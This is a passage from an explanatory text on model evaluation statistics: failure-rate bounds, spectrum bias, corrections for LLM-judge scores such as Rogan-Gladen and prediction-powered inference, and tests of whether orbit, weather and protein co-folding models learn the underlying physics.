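Only the ten mistakes support the intended reading here, because the scanner model would probably have made fewer. The mistakes count as evidence only if the tester knows both accuracy rates in advance.

The tester should multiply the likelihood ratio by the odds before the test. If the shortcut seemed ten times as likely as the intended reading beforehand, three correct answers on mismatched images make the odds about 583 to 1 in favour of the intended reading.

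The figure of 5,832 also depends on the images being independent, and it compares only two possibilities. A model that detects the tubes and wires attached to very ill patients might also be right on 85% of the mismatched images. Three correct answers favour the lung model over that one by only about 1.2 to 1.

### How many cases are enough?

Deciding between two readings can take very few cases, but estimating how often a model fails takes many more. If a model fails on a share r of cases, it passes n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of r that makes this probability 5%:

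r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Cases passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three correct answers can thus make the scanner reading very unlikely and still be compatible with a model that fails more often than it succeeds. If there is one failure, the tester needs 473 cases instead of 299 to keep the bound at 1%.

A common shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which puts the bound at 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out that the rule requires independent cases with a constant probability of failure. The bound of 9.5% does not apply if a tester makes 30 X-rays by slightly rotating one image.

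The bound is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it in further calculations to be cautious can backfire, and that it is better to combine the data with other knowledge. Someone who considered every failure rate equally plausible beforehand would expect a rate of about 3% after 30 passes. The difference matters when comparing a model that has no failures in 30 cases with one that has five in 100. Using the upper bound for the first (9.5%) and the observed rate for the second (5%) makes the first look worse only because the figures measure different things. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this.

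### Cases that are too easy

These bounds apply only to cases like the ones tested. Suppose a model detects 98% of severe pneumonias and 60% of mild ones. If 90% of the tester's pneumonia cases are severe, the model detects 94% of all the pneumonia cases in the test. In a clinic where 30% of pneumonia cases are severe, it detects 71%.

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes an analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of patients without them. (A percentage could hardly rise that much, so the figure is presumably a ratio of odds.)

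American police forces train officers to judge whether someone is under the influence of drugs. One laboratory study of their accuracy highlighted results from people who had taken three and six times the usual prescription dose. According to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, the officers did worse at the lower dose for every drug tested at more than one dose. Two other studies included only drivers already arrested for impaired driving.

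Known cases are especially prone to this bias because the cases with the most certain answers are often the most extreme. Cancer researchers, for example, often develop blood tests using patients with advanced disease and healthy volunteers. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* notes that such groups don't resemble the people a screening programme would test, who have no symptoms and may have early disease or other illnesses.

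The bias isn't always large. When *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* left out four studies that had recruited separate control groups, the test's estimated accuracy barely changed. But only five studies remained, and the 95% range for the share of infected patients detected was 59% to 92%, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

Even if the cases are equally hard, a test set can have the wrong proportions. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people. In a test with equal numbers of each, 90% of the people it flags are ill. In a population where 1% are ill, it flags 0.9% of the population correctly and 9.9% wrongly, so only about 8% of the flagged people are ill. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, explain that researchers no longer recommend recruiting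 ill and healthy people separately, except for a first evaluation. They still had to do this in a study of hearing tests at school entry, because hearing loss was so rare that an ordinary sample would have contained too few cases. Testers who plant rare faults can likewise estimate the true-positive and true-negative rates, but they need outside information about how common the fault is to estimate what share of alarms will be false.

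### Seen cases, repeated tuning and new ranges

A model may pass because it saw the cases in training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) defines benchmark contamination as overlap between the training data and the test, which can expose a model to the test's content or to closely related knowledge. If a model can solve 60% of new problems and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 68%. A memorised case gives no evidence about which quantity the model computes on other inputs, because the model will give the memorised answer either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). The tester can check for memorisation by changing details that alter the correct answer, or by writing new cases after training has finished.

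Testing many versions of a model on the same cases and reporting only the best one inflates results, just as reporting only the best of many analyses does. A model that fails 10% of the time has a 4.2% chance of passing all of 30 independent cases. If developers test 20 such versions, and the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one passes all 30 is 58%. Reporting only that version would suggest a failure rate below 9.5% when the actual rate is 10%. Versions of the same model usually share many failures, so the true chance is probably lower than 58%, but still higher than the 4.2% for a single attempt. The chosen version would have only a 4.2% chance of passing a fresh set of 30 cases.

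A pass also provides little evidence about inputs outside the tested range. The printer model discussed earlier was tested on repairs of 0 to 120 minutes. Even if it had predicted all of them correctly, planners would have no good reason to trust its estimate for an eight-hour repair. If no repair in its training data took longer than two hours, the model may never predict a longer one.

### What a failure leaves open

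If a model's output on a known case doesn't match the expected answer, the fault may lie in the model, the answer key or the test set-up. For example, a program might have loaded an X-ray as a negative, so that the bones appeared black, or a tester might have read an output in hours as minutes.

The better the model, the more likely it is that an apparent failure comes from an error in the answer key. Suppose the key to a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the model's mistakes. If the model is right 90% of the time, it disagrees with the key on 11.6% of questions, and the key is wrong in about 16% of those disagreements. If the model is right 99% of the time, it disagrees on about 3%, and the key is wrong in about two-thirds of them. Experts who recheck an old test against a much better model should therefore expect to find many faults in the test.

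To find the cause of a failure, the tester can repeat the run, check the known answer by another method, and run a few very easy cases through the same set-up. If the model fails the easy cases too, the set-up is probably broken. Repeating the run helps because many systems don't always give the same output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper about automated checks on AI agents, reports that rerunning an unchanged set of tests typically changed the result by at most one case. A drop of one case in those tests could therefore have been chance.

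What a failure shows also depends on the claim being tested. One confirmed failure disproves the claim that a model is always right, but it hardly counts against the claim that the model is right 90% of the time, since we would then expect three failures in 30 cases. If a model gets most of the mismatched X-rays wrong, that is strong evidence against the claim that it relies on the lungs, but it might be relying on the scanner, on marks that the scanner's operators put on the film, or on both.

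### Correcting a number

If a tester knows how often a yes-or-no instrument errs, its overall count can still be useful. Suppose a model rates answers as good or bad, and let p be the share it rates good. Let TPR be its true-positive rate, the share of good answers that it rates good, and TNR its true-negative rate, the share of bad answers that it rates bad. If θ is the true share of good answers, then

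p = TPR × θ + (1 − TNR) × (1 − θ).

The first term counts good answers that the model rates good, and the second counts bad answers that it rates good. Solving for θ gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

θ = (p + TNR − 1)/(TPR + TNR − 1).

Suppose the model rates 70% of the answers good, with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a true-negative rate of 0.6. The true share of good answers is then (0.7 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3/0.5, or 60%. This is consistent with the model's ratings, because if 60 of 100 answers are good, the model rates 54 of them and 16 of the 40 bad ones as good, for a total of 70.

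The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect instrument and 0 for one that is equally likely to label good and bad answers "good". *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails at J = 0 because the instrument's output then contains no information about the true share.

Dividing by a small J magnifies errors well before that point. The tester estimates the two rates from known cases, and with only 40 known bad answers, a measured true-negative rate of 0.6 has a 95% range of about 0.45 to 0.75. Over that range, the corrected share in the example goes from 43% to 69%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that several common methods for calculating a range for the corrected share treat both rates as exactly known. Ranges calculated this way can be far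 too narrow.

The formula can give impossible answers when there are very few known cases. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studied language models that recommend films and products, and used another language model to check whether each recommended title was in the catalogue. For the film catalogue, it estimated one error rate from three human labels, and three of the four corrected shares came out below zero.

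The formula can't correct for missed defects when the judge flags nothing, because p is then 0 and the corrected share is zero or negative, whatever the error rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that reported no defects in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a correction that doesn't need the two error rates. The tester has a model's predictions for a large set of cases and the true answers for a small random sample from the same population. The estimate is the model's average on the large set minus its average error on the small one:

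estimate = (average prediction on the large set) − (average of prediction minus truth on the labelled sample).

Suppose a model rates 70% of 10,000 answers as good. People then label another 200 answers, chosen at random, and rate 61% of them good, while the model rates 72% of the same 200 good. The model's figure is 11 points too high on this sample, so subtracting 11 points from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 59%.

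The estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, because the labelled sample measures the model's bias directly. A better model makes the estimate more precise, since the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from how much the model's errors vary between cases. If those errors vary a lot, adding the predictions can make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. To avoid this, a later version, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays right on average for any fixed λ, and that a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as using the human labels alone.

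The table compares the methods for the model with rates of 0.9 and 0.6, using 10,000 of its ratings, 200 human labels and a true share of 60%. The figures come from the standard formulas.

| Method | 95% range around the estimate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 6.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ± 10.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 6.4 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ± 5.8 points |

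With this model, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the model. With 200 human labels, the best method gives the precision of about 278, which is a useful but modest gain for 10,000 extra ratings.

### Correcting the scores of AI judges

Developers now often use one language model to grade the answers of another, and many report the share of answers the judge accepts as if it were the share that are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that if a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, the raw score is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are correct and too low when more than 75% are. Such a judge therefore understates the gap between weak and strong models.

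Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan-Gladen formula, with a range that accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates. If this judge accepts 30% of a very large number of answers, the tester needs about 200 human labels to get a 95% range less than 10 points wide. But people could label 200 of the test answers instead of using the judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising good and bad answers has to be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected score can be more precise than a score based only on the same number of human labels. They tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was good enough, though one was on an easier benchmark.

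In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the corrections on other votes from the same website. They used two judges to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, and gave the methods human votes for a random 10% of the comparisons. They repeated this with 1,000 random samples and calculated a 90% range each time. In some cases, the uncorrected range missed the true value in every sample. The Rogan-Gladen range always contained it, but was 76 to 96 points wide on a 100-point scale. The PPI++ range was 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about 90% of the time, as it should.

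PPI++ clearly did better than Rogan-Gladen here, but the judges seem to have added little or nothing. A tenth of the data was only 41 to 49 votes per comparison, and for that many votes the ordinary formula gives a range about 24 to 26 points wide without any judge.

### When the corrections fail

Prediction-powered inference, in its basic form, assumes that the labelled sample comes from the same population as the rest. Suppose a tester labels answers from a set in which 60% are good, and finds that the judge's estimate is ten points too high. The tester then uses the same judge and the same labels for a set in which only 30% are good. The judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 60% of bad ones, so it accepts 55% of the new set. Subtracting ten points gives 45%, which is still 15 points too high. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct figure, (0.55 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.6 − 1), or 30%. Lee and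 colleagues prefer it for this reason.

Rogan-Gladen instead assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this assumption when it used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. It estimated the rates, 0.871 and 0.968, from 164 pairs with known answers and applied them to 65,704 pairs. The paper acknowledges the assumption, which may well be reasonable for comments of the same kind.

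The assumption is riskier when a tester compares two models. Suppose models A and B both give good answers 60% of the time, but B's bad answers are more persuasive, so the judge rejects 60% of A's bad answers and only 40% of B's. The judge accepts 70% of A's answers and 78% of B's. If the tester corrects both scores with the rates measured on A, A gets 60% and B gets 76%. The correction doubles the false gap between the models from 8 points to 16.

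*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an even larger error on real data. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% range from 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points, with a range from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true value.

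Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between them, and making a weaker claim when J is low or the difference is large. These checks can't guarantee a good result. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind.

A similar calculation applies when a tester wants to certify that a model fails less often than some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off at the share of answers the judge would flag if the model failed exactly that often, then lower it to allow for uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the judge flags 80% of failures and 10% of good answers. At the limit, it would flag 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10%, or 13.5%, of all answers. If the tester estimated the judge's rates from 10 known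 failures and 190 known good answers, and the judge checks 10,000 answers, allowing for uncertainty lowers the cut-off to about 9.9%. But the judge flags 10% of good answers, so even a model that never failed would probably not be certified. If human reviewers checked 200 of that model's answers and found no failures, they could put an upper bound of 1.5% on its failure rate. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which adding a judge helps, and emphasise how much is lost because testers have to estimate the judge's error rates.

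All these methods also assume that the human labels are right and that people made them without help from the judge. In the study of film and product recommendations, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which may have biased their answers towards it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, human experts scored only 15 of 54 code samples. A model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so agreement with the full set of labels was mostly agreement with a model.

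How testers choose cases also matters. Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier results don't affect which cases are chosen, but a website that ranks models may use earlier votes to decide which pair to show next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings made this way.

Even when every assumption holds, the corrected number estimates only the average label that people would have given. The correction doesn't make any single rating more reliable. The judge in the recommendation study made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, which partly canceled out and left its overall rate off by only 4 percentage points. The correction also can't fix a label that measures the wrong thing, such as cost instead of need.

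## Do models that predict well in physics and chemistry compute the intended quantities?

Physicists have an equation for the sun's pull on a planet, whereas nobody has one for a patient's need for care. Testers in physics and chemistry can therefore often compare a model's output with established theory. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for orbits. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets from the fact that they move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. The paper tests whether a network that predicts positions as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's force.

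### Five laws of gravity

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned from ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planets didn't move.

The force between a sun and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

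F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system and fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on these examples. Its forces at the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the network's outputs gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the distance doesn't appear at all.

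The search might have been at fault, so Vafa and colleagues also ran it on a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. The search found Newton's law all five times. This comparison slightly favours the simple method, because the network was given only positions and couldn't have worked out a planet's mass from them. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass. To compensate, the researchers included two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our own solar system, they also scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The network still did badly, so the missing masses can't be the whole explanation.

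### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some functions over others when many fit the data. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, then when it is trained on a new task about orbits, it should learn a function of the masses, relative positions and velocities, which together make up the state of the system. Vafa and colleagues built the inductive bias probe to test whether a network does this.

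The probe is easiest to follow in one of their simpler examples, a walker on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each symbol in a sequence moves it right (R), moves it left (L) or leaves it in place. The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The test has four steps:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 sequences with the labels of their final positions.
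3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Let ŷ(x) be the prediction for a sequence x. The two measures are

R-IB = P(ŷ(x) = ŷ(x′)) when x and x′ lead to the same state,

D-IB = 1 − P(ŷ(x) = ŷ(x′)) when they lead to different states.

The first measure checks whether the network treats inputs with the same state alike, and the second checks whether it treats inputs with different states differently. Like invariance and construct sensitivity, they are informative only together. Two different positions get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a D-IB of about 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

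On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB, although the next move it gave the highest probability was always legal. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, where different orders of moves can produce the same board, the transformer's most probable move was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 and 0.62.

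The researchers proposed another explanation for the Othello results, that the network tracks only which moves are legal next. If so, it should tend to confuse different boards that allow the same moves. It did, with a D-IB of 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for boards that allow different moves. Training on games still gave the network useful information about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned it to say which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an identical network that had not been trained on games.

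Orbits need a different version of the probe because their states vary continuously. For each pair of inputs, the researchers measure how alike the predictions are across many small tasks:

I(x, x′) = −(average over tasks of [ŷ(x) − ŷ(x′)]²).

A value near 0 means the predictions nearly always agree. They calculate the same figure for an oracle, a simple learner that knows the true state and learns from the same examples. The oracle is a fairer standard than perfection because 100 examples can't fully determine a function. If the network generalised as the oracle does, a plot of its figure against the oracle's would follow the diagonal. The orbit network's plot was far from the diagonal. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

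### Kepler or Newton?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word, so it had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the original network had learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a bin's position from the network's internal numbers had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match, and a circular orbit plotted from these estimates became four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

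Fewer bins help. In small experiments with a one-dimensional oscillation, the mismatch followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training points. Halving the number of bins therefore reduces the mismatch by a factor of about 2.5.

Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried that and found it worked less well. The network's predictions become its next inputs, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

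Even then, the network didn't become Newtonian until they also shortened its context, the number of past positions it sees. They measured how well they could read two kinds of quantity from its internal numbers:

| Past positions | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did. With two, it has to use something like Newton's method. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

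r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration caused by the sun's pull. The two positions supply everything except a, so the network has to work that out.

This reply has limits. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the inductive bias probe or search for a force formula, and a network may not use a quantity that can be read from it. They also gave every orbit a sun of the same mass, whereas the original simulations varied the mass by a factor of ten. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but working out its sun's mass takes at least a third, so a network given only two couldn't have solved the original problem.

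The original failure is good evidence about one trained network and its successors built in the same way. It isn't evidence that transformers in general cannot learn force, because changing the input format and context changed what the network computed. Failing a test of Newton's law also doesn't show what a network computes instead. The network with 100 positions would probably fail such a test, but it had found the ellipses, which correctly describe the orbits.

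### Four experiments with artificial weather

The equations of the atmosphere are well known but have no exact solution for real weather, so traditional forecasting programs solve them approximately on a grid. Since 2022, several groups have instead trained neural networks on ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. One of them, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, produces a forecast thousands of times faster than a traditional program.

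Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, wanted to know whether Pangu-Weather had learned how the atmosphere works or only which weather patterns tend to follow one another. They started from the average atmosphere of a season, which is smoother than any single day in the training data, and held it steady with the rule

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

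Here x is the state of the atmosphere, N is one forecast step by Pangu-Weather, x̄ is the seasonal average and f is an optional constant push. If x equals x̄ and f is zero, nothing ever changes. Anything that happens must therefore come from a disturbance the researchers add. They tried four, for which theory and observation had already established what should happen:

1. They warmed the tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1 °C a day. The expected wind pattern formed near the heat, and waves slowly spread into both hemispheres.
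2. They added a trough of low pressure, high up at the western end of the North Pacific storm track. Storms developed at the surface, and smaller ones known as polar lows appeared behind them. In summer conditions, the storms were much weaker and there were no polar lows.
3. They lowered the pressure about 5.5 km above the ground without adding any wind. Air began to flow towards the low, then turned clockwise until, after six hours, it was blowing almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure. This balance, called geostrophic, results from the Earth's rotation.
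4. They placed an area of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic. It grew into a hurricane if it started more than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) below normal pressure, but not if it was weaker. A strong low died out when they removed all moisture from the air.

Hakim and Masanam expected Pangu-Weather to fail because nothing in its training prevented a local disturbance from affecting the whole globe at once. The fourth experiment is particularly convincing because it includes null cases, in which no hurricane should form.

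But the standard for passing was loose. Hakim and Masanam describe the results as correct "qualitatively, if not quantitatively". They set no tolerance and didn't run the same experiments on a physics-based model.

### Weak updraughts and blurred storms

In the same year, Massimo Bonavita of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a leading physics-based model, examined Pangu-Weather's ordinary forecasts in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023). He found that winds flowed together and apart too weakly, and that this weakness grew during the first day. Air that flows together near the ground has to rise, so he could calculate vertical motion from the horizontal winds. Over the sea, vertical motion was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts with the same grid spacing. This weakness matters to forecasters because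 rising air produces rain. The averages covered only a few days in September 2023.

Pangu-Weather's forecasts also lacked detail. Its grid points are about 28 km apart, but it lost energy in features smaller than about 500 to 700 km. In a forecast for Typhoon Doksuri more than five days ahead, it predicted a much weaker storm than occurred, with a central pressure of 986 hPa instead of the actual 944 hPa. ECMWF's model predicted 957 hPa.

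The usual error scores favor this blurring. Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 10 m/s in one of two places, with equal probability. A forecast that chooses one place is right half the time. Otherwise it is wrong by 10 m/s in both places, for a total squared error of 200, so its expected squared error is 100. A forecast of 5 m/s in both places never matches what happens, but it scores better on average because its squared error is always 25 + 25 = 50.

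Pangu-Weather could pass Hakim and Masanam's experiments and still have these faults, because the two studies tested different claims. The disturbances in the experiments extended 1,000 km or more from their centres, well above the scale at which Pangu-Weather's forecasts blur. Hakim and Masanam also looked mainly at whether storms formed, which way they moved and how winds turned. A model can get all of this right even if its updraughts are 40% too weak. One can therefore trust Pangu-Weather to show how a large disturbance will spread, but not how much air will rise in it.

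### Measuring five weather models

*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) turns such checks into nine standard measures and applies them to forecasts for every day of 2020. It compares ECMWF's physics-based model with three purely data-driven models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi) and with NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with a program that solves physical equations. The table gives five of the measures for ten-day forecasts.

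| Measure | ECMWF | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | FuXi | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in water content (% a day) | −0.10 | −0.27 | +0.18 | no data | +0.02 |
| Drift in total energy (% a day) | −0.010 | −0.018 | −0.002 | no data | +0.003 |
| Finest detail retained (km) | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 3,128 | 315 |
| Excess geostrophic imbalance (m/s) | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 28.8 | −0.5 |
| Excess hydrostatic imbalance (m²/s²) | −1.7 | −12.3 | −19.5 | −33.6 | −11.9 |

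The ideal value is zero in every row except the third, where the finest possible value is 112 km for most models and 315 km for NeuralGCM. The hydrostatic row shows whether the thickness of a layer of air matches its temperature.

No data-driven model fails every test. GraphCast keeps total energy steadier than ECMWF's model does, but it blurs more than Pangu-Weather. FuXi's winds stop matching its pressures, and its fine detail is unreliable because it adds energy at small scales, where the other models lose it. Kasteleyn and colleagues' result for Pangu-Weather's blurring agrees well with Bonavita's estimate, but the two studies disagree on geostrophic balance. Bonavita found that the part of the wind that departs from balance was too weak, while Kasteleyn and colleagues found slightly too much imbalance. The studies used different formulas, dates and latitudes, so each result could be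 right for its own setup.

The last row shows why the target is ERA5's imbalance rather than perfect balance. All the learned models are more balanced than ERA5, probably because they smooth away irregularities. Ranking the models by smallest imbalance would have put FuXi first.

NeuralGCM would have passed one of its tests almost regardless of what it predicted. Its mass of dry air hardly drifted in that test, but the mass of air is calculated mainly from surface pressure, and the calculation used surface pressure from ERA5 instead of from the model. NeuralGCM's steady energy at small scales is better evidence for combining networks with physics, though the model costs about six times as much to train as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather.

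ERA5 is also an imperfect reference. Judged against it, Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM appeared to beat ECMWF's model on a measure of how temperature falls with height. The order reversed when Kasteleyn and colleagues compared ECMWF's forecasts with ECMWF's own analysis of the weather instead. The data-driven models had learned from ERA5, so using it as the reference probably favoured them.

### Altering a protein's binding site

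Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, called the binding site. Co-folding models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, predict the protein's shape and the drug molecule's position together. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of molecules within 2 ångströms (about the length of one or two chemical bonds) of their measured position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

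A model could do this by calculating how atoms attract and repel each other, or by recognising a familiar protein and recalling where molecules usually sit on it. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, designed cases on which these readings differ. They replaced all the amino acids that form the binding site, leaving the rest of the protein unchanged, in three ways:

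1. They used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that holds the molecule in place.
2. They used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket.
3. They replaced each amino acid with one of very different size or chemical character.

They first tried four models on CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. With glycine, all four still put ATP in the same place, even though the positive charges that had held its negatively charged end were gone. With phenylalanine, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left ATP entirely within the pocket. The other two moved it somewhat, and several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

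The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a structure that was not in the data, MEK1 with an inhibitor. Three of the four models placed the inhibitor in almost the same position after every change to the protein. The fourth misplaced it even in the unaltered protein. The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes. Where its confidence was high, it placed the molecule correctly in 78% of the unaltered proteins. After the alterations, it still placed the molecule in the original position in 42% to 52%.

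Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the expected answer comes from chemical reasoning. That reasoning is weakest for the glycine substitutions, because co-folding models always put the molecule somewhere, and the enlarged, empty pocket may still be the best available place. The phenylalanine substitutions are a stricter test because two atoms can't occupy the same space.

The models took some account of chemistry. When the researchers modified a sugar molecule step by step so that it could form fewer bonds with its pocket, Chai-1 moved it out of the pocket after the first change. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it gradually, and Boltz-1 was the slowest to respond.

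Later work has found similarly mixed results. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes how Boltz-2, released in June 2025, can apply simple physical rules while it builds a structure, for example to push apart atoms that are too close. Such rules can prevent overlaps, but they don't by themselves let the model predict that a molecule no longer binds. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with experimentally measured changes in shape after single mutations. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 had about the same limited accuracy, particularly for mutations that changed the protein most.

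A single prediction may also not show what a model has learned about a protein's less common shapes. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) introduced a way to sample the rare structures that Boltz-2 can generate and estimate the probability it assigns them. For several proteins, the changes of shape were physically reasonable. However, Boltz-2 assigned too much probability to shapes resembling the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim concluded that the model had learned some physics and memorised examples.

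### Is a good forecast enough?

Someone who only wants to know tomorrow's temperature may not care how a model arrives at it. This argument is stronger for weather forecasts than for the care score, because the label, tomorrow's measured temperature, is very nearly what the user wants to know and is available a day later. Bonavita accepts that data-driven models are useful where large-scale weather determines the outcome and users don't need a physically consistent forecast. The orbit experiments also support the argument. Liu and colleagues found that networks with longer contexts made more accurate long-range predictions, because they fit an ellipse, which is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force. An astronomer who only needs positions should prefer a longer-context network, even though it has learned Newton's force less precisely.

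A model with good average skill can still predict poorly in the cases a user cares about most. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's model on 104 storms in the northwest Pacific, starting both models from ECMWF's data.

| Type of path | Storms | Pangu-Weather's average error compared with ECMWF's |
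|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 13.5% smaller |
| Looping | 7 | 32.9% smaller |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 9.4% larger |

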